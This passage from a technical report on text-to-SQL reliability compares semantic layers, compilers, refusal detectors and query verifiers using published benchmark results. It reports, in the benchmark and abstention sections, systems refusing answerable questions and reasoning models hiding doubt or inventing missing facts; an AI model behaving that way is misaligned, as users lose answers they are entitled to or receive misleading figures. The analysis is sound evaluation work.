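    filters: orders.status = 'paid', customers.account_type = 'ordinary'
    date: orders.order_date
  order_value:
    sum: orders.amount
    date: orders.order_date
links:
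  orders.customer_id -> customers.customer_id  (many orders, one customer)
```

The model receives the names of the measures with a short description of each. For "What was revenue last month?" it submits a request like this:

```
{"measure": "revenue", "from": "2026-11-01", "before": "2026-12-01"}
```

The software looks up the definition of revenue and copies its formula and two filters. One filter needs a column from *customers*, so the software follows the declared link and adds the join. It then adds the dates and writes the same seven-line query that a model would have written if it had made no mistakes. The query returns $500. The model can't leave out the refund filter, because the software writes it.

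If the manager asks for profit and the model requests a measure with that name, the software returns an error because the definitions contain no such measure. It also returns an error if the manager asks for revenue by warehouse and there is no declared link from *orders* to a table of warehouses.

*A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes a request format with three lists, for measures, filters and the categories to group by. Each database has its own file of permitted joins, which also records any cleaning a join needs, such as removing stray spaces from a customer number.

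The software can also block joins that count rows twice. dbt Labs' *Joins* explains how its program, MetricFlow, finds a path between tables from the keys that a company using it has declared. For each key, that company states whether the values are unique in a table or can repeat. MetricFlow doesn't allow a join from a table where the key is unique to one where it can repeat, because that join can duplicate rows, as the join from orders to instalments did when it turned a total of 150 into 250. MetricFlow also has the database plan each query with EXPLAIN before running it. According to dbt Labs, this can reveal problems such as missing columns and ambiguous join paths.

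### What the software guarantees

As long as the definitions and the version of the software stay the same, the same choice always gives the same SQL. Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, states the guarantee with these conditions and adds that it doesn't cover whether the model chose correctly. Ganz and Perigaud go a little further and call the query "guaranteed to be correct" if the model picks the right measure and categories, but this is true only if the definition is also right and the software has no faults.

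A model can still write different queries for the same question. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes requests in a small query language and software converts them to SQL. In 20 runs of each question, the model wrote an average of 11 different queries per question, all of which returned the right result.

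For the manager, the possible outcomes include these:

| What happens | What the manager gets |
|---|---|
| The model picks revenue for November | $500, the right answer |
| The model picks order value for November | $1,000, a silent failure |
| The model picks revenue for the last thirty days | $600, a silent failure |
| The company now marks some paid orders "settled", but the definition still says "paid" | A figure that is too low, a silent failure |
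| The model requests profit | An error message |

The insurance data that many of these studies use provides a realistic example of the first kind of problem. A worked example for SLayer, another program that builds queries from definitions, includes a measure called total_loss_amount, which adds loss payments and loss reserves. But one question in the benchmark defines loss as the sum of four amounts, including expense payments and expense reserves. A model that chose total_loss_amount for that question would produce a valid query, but the total would leave out the expenses.

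Faults in the software can also cause silent failures. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about hurricanes and US states that needed three tables with no declared links between them. When the model requested a measure with a filter on states, the software dropped the filter without an error and built the rest of the query. The model was only exploring at that stage, but in a product that returned the result directly, the user would have seen a number that ignored the filter. A buyer can test for this fault by requesting a filter the software cannot apply and checking that it returns an error.

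### One insurance dataset behind many results

Much of the evidence for this approach comes from a single dataset. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, took 13 of the 199 tables in a standard data model for insurers, filled them with sample data and wrote 43 questions. GPT-4 answered 16.7% correctly when it had only the schema, and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph, a network of business concepts linked to the tables. The model still wrote the query, in SPARQL, and software translated it into SQL. On questions that needed more than four tables, GPT-4 answered none correctly when it wrote SQL directly and more than a third correctly with the graph.

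Many later tests reused the data. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024) added a query check to the knowledge graph and let the system answer "unknown", which left an error rate of 19.44%. dbt Labs tested its own layer on 11 of the questions in 2023 and again in 2026. Cube's *Semantic Layers* reports 100% on the same 11 questions, and Ai and Muller-Molina both used the dataset in 2026.

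All of these results could therefore reflect the same quirks in the tables, so they don't confirm one another as tests at five different companies would. The questions and reference queries have also been public since 2023, so recent models may have been trained on them. And the companies that ran the benchmark each chose a small part of it, except for data.world, whose researchers created it. dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs* explains that the 11 questions all need totals, averages or similar calculations and relatively few joins, because the company expected people to ask its layer questions of that kind.

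### dbt Labs' comparison

In the 2026 test, Ganz and Perigaud ran each of the 11 questions 20 times with two models. One method gave the model the whole schema and asked it for SQL. The other let the model choose measures and categories from dbt's semantic layer. Three of the questions needed longer chains of joins than the semantic layer's software, MetricFlow, supports. It can link up to three tables, according to dbt Labs.

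| Method and model, original tables | Eight questions within reach | Three questions out of reach | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Semantic layer, GPT-5.3 Codex | 100% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Direct SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 70% | 64.5% |
| Direct SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | 51.2% | 100% | 64.5% |

The layer was only eight points more accurate overall, but its failures were of a different kind. With either model, it gave 160 right answers in 220 runs, and according to dbt the other 60 ended in errors. Direct SQL gave 142 right answers and 78 failures. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of X and all 78 failures were wrong numbers, direct SQL scores 142 − 78X, while the layer scores 160 for any X.

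The 60 errors would count as false refusals in a product, because the database holds the data needed to answer the three questions. GPT-5.3 Codex answered all three correctly every time by writing SQL. dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort* nevertheless says that the questions test whether models "correctly refuse or fail gracefully".

Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to add the fewest tables and definitions that would let the layer answer all 11 questions. It added three dbt models, which join existing tables in advance. The layer's accuracy rose to 98.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. Direct SQL also improved, to 90.0% and 84.1%, because the language models had fewer joins to work out.

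This comparison favours the layer in two ways. First, the extra tables were designed for the test questions, and a company can't design tables around questions its staff haven't asked yet. Second, direct SQL had less information. According to Muller-Molina, four of the 11 questions depend on a link that normally runs through a table called Agreement, which is missing from the schema. A model writing SQL against the original tables had to guess the link, so some of its failures came from the missing table.

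### Whether the layer ever gives a wrong number

Ganz and Perigaud write that the layer reports when it can't answer a question and "never silently returns wrong data". Some failures in their own results could contradict this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2%, so four of its 220 runs failed, even though the layer covered every question by then.

The larger Claude Opus 4.6 did worse. In a preliminary test on the original tables, it scored about 87% on the eight questions within reach at each of the four reasoning-effort settings. Each setting had 40 runs, five per question, so Opus failed about five times per setting, as it would if it missed the same question on every run. Random errors would probably have varied more between settings.

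Such a pattern has two plausible explanations. Opus may have kept choosing a measure or category that sounded right but wasn't, in which case the software would have built a valid query and returned a wrong number. Or it may have kept writing a request that the software rejected, which would be an explicit failure. Ganz and Perigaud score both as incorrect and don't give separate counts, so their figures don't show whether "never" is true. Checking would require sorting the failed runs in the benchmark's public repository into errors and wrong results.

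The layer's design makes "never" unlikely in any case, because the software checks that a request is valid, and a request for order value is as valid as one for revenue. Results in the first version of the test also depended heavily on what the model chose to request. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83% on the eight questions the layer could answer, and dbt Labs found that adding one description to the definitions moved several questions from 0% correct to 100%.

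An update to that 2023 report also records a wrong result that a reader had to find. The question about the average time to settle a claim gave incorrect results because two database systems handle part of the SQL differently.

Even the perfect scores don't rule out failures, because they are based on so few questions. A layer that failed on three in ten of the questions within its reach would still answer all of eight randomly chosen ones correctly about 6% of the time.

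### A compiler that controls more of the query

Ai's study, published in August 2026, counts wrong numbers and refusals separately. It uses the same insurance data but a stricter design, in which the model can't name a table, a column or a join. Software called a compiler turns the model's choice into SQL.

One question asks for the total premiums and total loss of each policy sold by agent 2, along with the policy holder. The database stores agents and policy holders in the same table, with a code that distinguishes them. A query that leaves out the code still runs, but it may treat a policy's buyer as its seller.

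In Ai's system, the model first marks the important phrases in the question, such as "total premiums" and "policy holder". The software matches them to approved concepts and lists the permitted routes between these. The model can read a description of each route before it picks one by its label. It then submits a plan, and the software checks, among other things, that the plan covers every measure in the question. If the plan passes, the compiler writes the joins and adds the code for agent or policy holder. It also adds up premiums and losses separately before combining them, so that a policy with several losses doesn't have its premium counted several times.

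If the software rejects the plan, the system retries once in a fresh conversation that includes only the reason for the rejection. If the second attempt also fails, the system refuses to answer.

Ai compared this system with direct SQL on 38 questions, with three runs each. Both used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| Result of 114 runs | Direct SQL | Compiled queries |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 113 |
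| Right on the test data, but the query looked flawed | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong number | 29 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

Even if the seven doubtful runs count as right, direct SQL scores 85 − 29X, which falls below zero once the penalty X passes about 2.9. The compiled system scores 113 at any penalty. It also got 37 of the 38 questions right in all three runs, compared with 21 for direct SQL.

The compiled system used the retry in ten runs, and nine of these ended with a right answer. The retry never turned a refusal into a wrong answer, which retries after a database error can do. This may be because the second attempt had to pass the same review and was limited to the same kind of approved options.

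Ai lists several reasons why the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the compiler:

- **Unequal information.** The compiled system had a detailed model of the insurance business, with roles, links and formulas. Direct SQL had only the schema.
- **Development on the test.** Ai improved the compiler and the other software while looking at the benchmark questions, and had no fresh set of questions to test the finished system.
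- **Exclusions made afterwards.** Ai removed six of the 44 questions after seeing the systems' outputs.
- **No way to refuse.** Direct SQL made one attempt and always had to produce a query, so it could not have scored anything in the refusal row.

The exclusions don't explain the overall gap. With all 44 questions included, the compiled system got 38 right in every run and direct SQL got 22. But the exclusions matter for the claim of no wrong numbers, because the compiled system got no credit in any run on five of the six excluded questions. Ai blames the reference queries for two of these and differences between database systems for the other three. That may well be right, but the person who decided to exclude the questions had also built the system.

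A language model, GPT-4o, judged the cases where the results didn't simply match, and nobody outside the project has reviewed its judgments. Ai also no longer has the test databases, so others can't repeat the measurements. And 38 questions are too few to show that wrong numbers are rare. If the compiled system answered 8% of such questions wrongly, it would still have about a one-in-25 chance of giving no wrong answers on all 38.

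### Separating the definitions from the compiler

In the comparisons by Ai and by dbt Labs, the semantic layer both supplied knowledge about the business and generated the SQL in place of the model. Khoeurn and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two changes using Kim and colleagues' agent, which works with a semantic layer but writes the final query itself.

Normally, the agent sends small requests to the compiler, reads the table and column names in the returned SQL, and uses them in its own query. Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the compiler with a lookup tool that returned the table and expression behind each business term without building a query. The agent saw almost the same number of columns on average in both set-ups. In a third set-up, the agent had neither tool and had to guess the names. The test used 332 questions from Spider 2.0, with three runs each.

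| Model and database system | Compiler | Lookup | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5% | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | 15.6% | 20.7% | 16.8% |

In three further tests, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced all the table and column names with meaningless codes, so the agent could no longer guess them. Without either tool, Gemini's accuracy fell to 22.2%. It scored 79.0% with the compiler and 87.4% with the lookup. The lookup beat the compiler in all eight tests, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

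The compiler did worse partly because it could join only tables with a direct link, and because 67 of the 436 measures defined for BigQuery failed to compile or failed a trial run. On BigQuery, Qwen3.5-27B used up its 20 tool calls in about a quarter of its runs with the compiler.

For accuracy, the definitions seem to matter more than the compiler, at least with an agent of this type. The study provides less evidence about silent failures, because the model wrote the final SQL in every set-up, so the compiler never controlled what reached the user. The score also counts query errors and wrong numbers together. A company that cares only about accuracy could start with a lookup, which is cheaper to run, but ruling out invented joins and filters still requires software that writes the final query.

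Kim and colleagues earlier reported a score of 94.15% for the same agent on the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0, but the benchmark's known errors make a score that high hard to interpret. They also warn that someone who improves definitions while looking at test questions can end up writing the expected answers into the descriptions.

### A larger test with much lower scores

In *SemPlan*, Teixeira (2026) compared four designs on 1,200 cases about an invented trading company, half in English and half in Brazilian Portuguese. The cases included ambiguous questions, follow-up questions and attempts to get around the rules. All four designs used gpt-5.6-luna at low reasoning effort.

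In the first design, the model wrote SQL, which had to pass strict safety checks before it ran. In the second, it could call only a fixed set of analysis tools. In the third, it submitted a structured request, and software built the query. The fourth added a memory of the conversation and a way to ask for clarification.

| Design | Answered | Asked back | Out of scope | Error | False refusals | "Answer correct" |
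|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL | 292 | 0 | 536 | 372 | 257 | 267 (22%) |
| Fixed tools | 210 | 29 | 214 | 747 | 22 | 271 (23%) |
| Structured request | 194 | 33 | 246 | 727 | 19 | 308 (26%) |
| Structured request with memory | 194 | 9 | 228 | 769 | 2 | 291 (24%) |

The column headings can mislead. With the structured request, 308 cases count as "answer correct", although the system gave only 194 answers. The measure must therefore include cases in which the system didn't answer, probably justified refusals, so subtracting "answer correct" from answers given doesn't yield the number of wrong answers.

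Teixeira also reports an "unsafe or invalid" rate of 31% for direct SQL and 61% for the structured request. Each rate is exactly the design's number of errors divided by 1,200. Most of these errors were explicit failures, in which a request failed to run or the model's output didn't have the required format, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the structured design gave more dangerous answers.

The published totals give only an upper limit on silent failures. Direct SQL gave 292 answers, so it can't have given more than 292 wrong numbers, and the structured request can't have given more than 194. The real figures could be far lower, and the structured request could even have given more wrong numbers than direct SQL.

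The test does show that structure can replace one kind of explicit failure with another. The structured designs hardly ever refused a question they should have answered, but they produced about twice as many errors as direct SQL did. A manager who needs a figure is no better served by an error from a badly formatted request than by a false refusal. Errors and false refusals together total 629 cases for direct SQL and between 746 and 771 for the other three.

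Differences in the questions probably explain much of the large gap between these results and dbt Labs' 100%. dbt's eight questions were clear, in English and answerable from definitions its staff had written for the same data. Teixeira used a single model with a tight limit on output length, and one person designed the cases and reviewed the reference answers. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a layer will fail rarely just because it fails visibly. The design with the clarification feature correctly decided whether to ask in only 8% of 84 ambiguous cases.

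### What the company pays for

The running costs can be small. In Teixeira's test, model calls cost about $0.0005 per case for a structured request, compared with $0.0009 for direct SQL. The main expense is writing the definitions and keeping them up to date. Ai's model of the insurance data has 26 relationships between business concepts, and someone has to state whether each one can multiply rows in each direction. A mistake could make the compiler count something twice.

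Definitions written in code may also depend on the database system. When Khoeurn and colleagues moved a set of these definitions from Snowflake to BigQuery, they had to rewrite 2,502 of the 2,591 expressions.

Language models can do some of this work. dbt's three additional models came from a prompt, and Muller-Molina's software derives most of its definitions from the tables and their values. With the original tables, the software answered the 11 insurance questions correctly in all 220 runs, including the three questions that dbt's layer couldn't answer. Muller-Molina's company, Bodo, develops the software, which needs about 11 model calls per question. If a language model drafts the definitions, someone who knows the data has to approve them, because the software will repeat any mistake in a definition in every answer that uses it.

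The company also can't answer as many questions this way. Kim and colleagues' request format can't express several common kinds of SQL, such as queries nested inside other queries. A new question may also need a measure that nobody has defined. The software must then refuse the question until someone adds the measure, even if an analyst could write the query in five minutes.

Ai considers the approach worthwhile when definitions are stable and many people use them, questions often need long chains of joins, and a wrong answer is expensive. Monthly revenue for a board report is one example. For a one-off look at a new dataset, written definitions and direct SQL are usually better.

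### Falling back to direct SQL

Many companies will want both a semantic layer and direct SQL. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for important figures and direct SQL for exploratory questions that the layer doesn't cover. Under dbt Labs' *Answering Natural Language Questions with dbt*, a set of instructions for AI agents, an agent should try the semantic layer first and then several other methods, including changing existing SQL. It should "exhaust options" before it says that it can't answer.

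Such a fallback brings back silent failures on the questions where the layer would have given an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the original insurance tables, the layer got 160 runs right and gave errors in the other 60. Direct SQL was right in 42 of those 60, so a fallback would have raised overall accuracy from 73% to 92% but returned up to 18 wrong numbers. It would have been worth using only if X was below 42/18, or about 2.3. With GPT-5.3 Codex, direct SQL got all 60 right, so the fallback would have been worth using at any penalty. A company should measure direct SQL's accuracy on its own out-of-reach questions, because the layer's score doesn't show how well direct SQL would answer them.

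The danger is greater if both kinds of answer look the same. A manager who has received correct figures from the layer for months has good reason to trust the next one, and can't tell that this time the model wrote the SQL. The answer should carry a label such as "Not based on an approved definition. The model wrote this query." The software should add the label because it records which route produced the number, whereas a model might omit the label or put it on the wrong answer.

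A label helps only if people read it and act on it. For figures that go to auditors or the board, the company can switch the fallback off and send the question to an analyst instead. In either case, it should keep a list of the questions the layer couldn't answer. If several people ask for revenue by warehouse, someone can define the missing link, and the next request won't need the fallback.

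## Deciding to refuse before any query is written

Some questions have no correct query because the company never recorded the data. No model, definition or compiler can answer them correctly, so the system has to refuse. If it can recognize them from the question and the schema, it can refuse before it writes any SQL or produces a number that could mislead someone.

### Telling the model to refuse

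The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt, such as "If the database cannot answer the question, reply 'unanswerable'." This can be done with any model, but models don't follow the instruction reliably.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models decline to answer more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A request for revenue that doesn't define revenue has the same gap, though none of the 20 datasets is about databases. The models recognized nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and hardly any in another. Larger versions of the same model did no better than smaller ones.

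Training models to reason step by step made them worse at deciding when to refuse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but not in their final answer, and they sometimes invented the missing fact. This is probably because their training rewards definite answers, as most benchmarks do.

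A prompt that described when to refuse helped both kinds of model without causing many more false refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but current ones still differ enormously in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the firm has since dropped those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

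*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The model with the lowest rate isn't always the most useful, because a model can keep its rate low by declining questions it would have answered correctly. The firm's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, equivalent to a penalty X of 1. The same results also include a score for a penalty of 10.

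| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 46 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 54 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.3 | 48 | −108 |

(The counts of wrong answers and Claude Opus 5.5's count of right answers follow from the published rates.) Carbon is the better of the two Gemini models until X reaches about 4. Above that, Argon is better because its fewer wrong answers outweigh Carbon's ten extra right answers.

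This test measures what a model remembers. In text-to-SQL, the prompt often shows that a question is unanswerable, for instance when the schema has no column for costs. A model that guesses at half-remembered facts may still notice a missing column. The rates can help a buyer choose which models to test, but they don't predict how often a model will refuse questions about a database.

### Missing columns and missing values

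Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, tested refusal prompts on a 25-table database of cancer biomarkers. They had GPT-4o draft questions that the database can't answer and kept 80, ten of each of eight kinds. They gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B the schema and rules for when to reply "unanswerable question".

With the rules alone, the model recognized just over a third of the 80 unanswerable questions. Adding examples of answerable questions with their SQL raised the share to about half on average, slightly more than adding examples of unanswerable ones did. With both kinds of example, the share reached nearly 80%. On 99 answerable questions, the examples of unanswerable ones didn't reduce the share of right answers, which was about 60%.

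The overall figure hides large differences between kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Recognized, with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing column | The 3D structure of a protein | Nearly all |
| Missing context | "What are the genes that cause it?" | All |
| Unclear comparison | "Which biomarkers are more reliable?" | 90% |
| Missing value | Genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues" | 50% |
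| Ambiguous column | The "score" of a gene in lung cancer | 30% |

A model can easily notice that a table or column is missing, because the schema lists them all. But the schema doesn't list the values in each column. Suppose the sales manager asks how many orders customers cancelled in November. The schema shows that *orders* has a text column called status, which looks like the right place. It doesn't show that the column only holds "paid" or "refunded", because the company deletes cancelled orders. The model filters on "cancelled", the database returns 0, and the manager concludes that nobody cancelled.

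If a column has few permitted values, as a status column does, a developer can list them in the prompt or let the model look them up before it decides whether to refuse. Both are harder for a column with thousands of customer names. Even with the full list, someone has to tell the model whether a value is absent because nothing of that kind happened or because the company doesn't record it.

When columns were ambiguous, the model often found one that fitted and wrote the query without detecting that another fitted too. The schema does contain evidence of the ambiguity, but to find it the model has to keep checking columns after one fits.

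Each kind has only ten questions, so 50% means five questions and 30% means three. The 80% is probably higher than a company would get at first. For each question, the software picked the most similar unanswerable questions from the same set of 80 as examples, so a question about a missing column could come with other questions about missing columns. A company would need to collect such examples from its own users. It may be able to do so quickly, because Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were ambiguous or unanswerable.

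Saxer and colleagues also tried sending database errors back to the model for correction. The errors disappeared, but the number of wrong results rose, possibly because some retries turned explicit failures into silent ones.

### Reading the model's internal activations

Prompting a model to refuse works only if the model writes the refusal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often give an answer even though their internal state indicates that the problem has no solution. This suggests basing the decision to refuse on the model's internal state instead of its reply.

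Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, built a system that does this:

1. The system gives the schema and the question to an open model with 8 billion parameters. As the model processes the text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word.
2. The system copies the activations from one layer near the middle of the model.
3. A small classifier, called a probe, reads them and estimates the probability that the database can answer the question.
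4. If the probability is below a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the model goes on to write the SQL.

Training the probe leaves the large model unchanged. It requires about 300 questions that people have labelled as answerable or not, and takes about ten minutes on one powerful graphics processor. The builder sets the threshold using separate questions, so a company that penalises wrong answers heavily can make the system stricter without retraining.

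Deciding when to refuse is difficult because most of the prompt is schema, while the sign of trouble may be a single word with no matching column. On one dataset, a very simple probe scored 70.4 and the full design scored 87.1. Ren and colleagues attribute much of this difference to a component that reduces the influence of irrelevant parts of the schema, but removing it lowered the score only to 85.4.

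They tested the probe on four datasets, which were questions about a Chinese company's data in areas such as stocks and staffing, pairs of clear and ambiguous questions (AMBROSIA), a mix of answerable and unanswerable database questions (TriageSQL), and a reading-comprehension test without SQL. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of the relevant questions it flags. A perfect detector scores 100. The results are for Qwen-3-8B, except in the DeepSeek row.

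| Method | Company data | AMBROSIA | TriageSQL | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRefusal | 98.8 | 80.9 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier probe | 97.8 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 84.6 |
| Prompting DeepSeek-Chat to judge the question | 97.2 | 70.3 | 77.8 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Comparing ten sampled outputs | 72.7 | 58.0 | 66.6 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| Asking the model to rate itself | 68.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 87.4 | 68.0 |

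Much of LatentRefusal's lead over the earlier probe, SAPLMA, comes from the reading test. On the three database sets alone, LatentRefusal averages 88.9 and SAPLMA 87.2, a small gap for test sets of 300 questions each. The lead over prompting is larger, about seven points, though a newer model might do better with the same prompt. The method that compares sampled outputs may have scored too low, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because they compared the wording of the queries and not the results.

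The F1 score also hides something a buyer needs to know. On TriageSQL, the probe found 99.8% of the questions in the category it was looking for, but only 77.2% of its flags were right. Ren and colleagues don't state whether that category was answerable or unanswerable questions, and the two possibilities describe very different products. Their accuracy figure implies that about half the test questions were in the category and that the probe wrongly flagged about 30% of the rest. Applied to 1,000 questions of which 200 are unanswerable, those rates would mean:

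| If the category was | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | About 2 of 800 | About 60 of 200 |
| Unanswerable questions | About 240 of 800 | Almost none |

The training labels mark answerable questions with a 1, which suggests that the top row applies. If so, the probe hardly ever refuses an answerable question but lets nearly a third of the unanswerable ones through. A company can check which row applies by running the probe on its own test questions, and it can move the threshold if it wants a different balance between the two errors.

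The probe is fast enough to screen every question without a noticeable delay. It adds about 2 milliseconds to the 52 that the model needs to read the prompt, whereas comparing ten sampled outputs takes ten passes through the model. Ren and colleagues report 740 milliseconds for that method in one place, but their table implies about 520.

The method needs access to activations, which companies such as OpenAI don't offer for their closed models. The probe also needs retraining on new labelled questions for each new subject area. It sometimes misses cases where a column has nearly the right meaning, such as a question about revenue when the database holds only gross profit, and the resulting figure would look plausible. It can also miss questions that need long chains of joins.

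### Stopping at the choice of tables

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, also read activations, but while a model chooses the tables and columns for a query. The model writes the names one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they look for the token where the list first goes wrong. They found that over 90% of wrong lists contained only one or two such tokens, and that replacing these tokens let the model complete the list correctly.

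The model gave nearly all its choices a probability close to 100%, whether they were right or wrong, so its confidence doesn't reveal these tokens. Chen and colleagues instead train a small classifier for each layer of the model to predict from the activations whether the current token is an error. They then combine the classifiers using a method that has a statistical guarantee.

The guarantee uses a method called conformal prediction. For each classifier, the builder sets aside examples with known answers and measures how far off the classifier's predictions are on them. For a new token, the method returns a set of labels, which can contain "error", "no error" or both. The builder chooses an error level α, and the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α.

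A majority vote combines the layers' label sets, so the combined set misses the true label only if at least half the layers miss it. On average, at most a share α of the layers miss it, so this happens for at most 2α of tokens. With α at 5%, the combined set contains the true label for at least 90% of tokens. The system raises an alarm if the set contains "error".

This guarantee applies to single tokens, so the risk of a mistake grows with the length of the list. With ten tokens, the possible errors of 10% each can add up to 100%, and the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a mistake somewhere in the list. The guarantee is also an average over all tokens, most of which are correct. If one token in fifty is an error, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 98% of the tokens and would meet the 90% guarantee while missing every error. Experiments are therefore needed to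 show whether the system catches errors. Chen and colleagues report that it chooses tables and columns almost perfectly on BIRD when a person helps after an alarm.

The basic guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the examples set aside for calibration. Chen and colleagues describe a version with a looser bound for cases where they don't, but do not study the effect of changing data. A company that adds a product line or renames its tables would need new examples, each labeled with the correct tables and columns. Like LatentRefusal, the method works only with models whose activations the builder can read.

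A model can choose the right tables and columns and still write the wrong query. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests on BIRD, the system wrote a correct query 64.5% of the time when given the full schema and 72.4% of the time when given exactly the right tables and columns. Some of the remaining failures are probably due to errors in BIRD's reference queries. But a model can also have the right columns, including *status*, and leave out the filter on refunds.

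### Asking the user what they meant

These studies mostly treat ambiguous questions as questions to refuse. Saxer and colleagues count "unanswerable question" as the right reply to "Which biomarkers are more reliable?", and Ren and colleagues include ambiguity in their definition of unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues count a clarifying question and a flat "I don't know" as equally successful. The two are very different for a user, because answering one clarifying question may lead to a right answer.

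Suppose the system has a 70% chance of correctly guessing what the manager means by revenue, and that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −2 and a refusal 0. Answering at once has an expected score of 0.7 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.1. If the manager's reply would raise the chance to 95%, and the interruption subtracts 0.1, asking has an expected score of 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 − 0.1, or 0.75. If the data are missing, asking only lowers the score by 0.1 and delays the refusal. A "can't answer" signal therefore has to include the reason, so that the system can choose between asking and refusing.

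Chen and colleagues tested a system that asks a person for help after an alarm. It works out which table the doubtful token belongs to and asks whether that table is relevant to the question. If it is, the model continues; otherwise, the system asks for the right table. In one BIRD question about the race with the fastest first lap, "race" could mean the race's name in one table or its number in another. The user can settle this in one reply, while a refusal would withhold an answer that the database holds.

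The nearly perfect results on BIRD depend on this help, and Chen and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. An analyst might, but the sales manager probably couldn't tell whether the right table is *orders* or *orders_old*. After a wrong reply, the model would query the wrong data with the user's apparent approval. Saxer and colleagues raise a similar concern about two other conversational systems, PRACTIQ and Sphinteract, which rely on users to identify the right columns or on schema explanations to guide them.

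A builder can avoid this by asking about the business instead of the database. For example, the manager can answer "Should revenue include orders that customers later returned?", and software or a model can translate the reply into a filter. It helps to show the figure for each reading only after the user has chosen, because someone who sees both first may pick the more flattering one.

Deciding when to ask for clarification is still hard for models, as Teixeira's test showed. For terms that often cause confusion, a company can write the rule itself, for example that any question about "sales" must specify gross or net.

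### Good questions with bad queries

Checking whether a question can be answered doesn't catch a wrong query written for an answerable question. "What was revenue last month?" is clear once finance has defined revenue, and the database holds the data, so even a perfect detector would accept it. If the model then writes a query that fails to exclude the test account, the manager gets $700 instead of $500. Chen and colleagues' alarm could catch this only if the model left the *customers* table or its account_type column out of its list.

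On many databases, wrong queries for answerable questions are the larger problem. BIRD's questions are all supposed to be answerable, yet GPT-4o got over 40% of them wrong in Hong and colleagues' test. Even a perfect detector of unanswerable questions would have let nearly all of those questions through, stopping only the ambiguous ones, so catching the other errors requires checking the finished query.

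## Checking the query before releasing the answer

A verifier examines a finished query and decides whether the user may see the result. It has no reference query to compare with, so it sometimes accepts wrong queries, which remain silent failures, and sometimes blocks correct ones, which causes false refusals. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct queries that it blocks.

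### Checking against fixed rules

The simplest verifier is software with a list of rules. At the sales manager's company, one rule could require every revenue query to include the filters for paid orders and ordinary customers. If the model leaves out the customer filter, the software sends the query back before the manager sees $700.

Some rules only duplicate the database's own checks. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* compares the names in a query with the live schema before running it, which avoids a failed attempt and identifies the wrong name. Catching silent failures also requires rules about what the data mean.

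*GROUND* has rules of this kind. It puts the company's definitions in the prompt, along with a statement of which rows the current user may see. The model writes the SQL, and software then checks that the query:

- uses only tables and columns that exist
- calculates each measure with the approved formula
- joins tables only through approved links
- counts at the right level, such as repair orders and not the lines within them
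- includes the filters that the measure requires
- covers only the rows that the user may see
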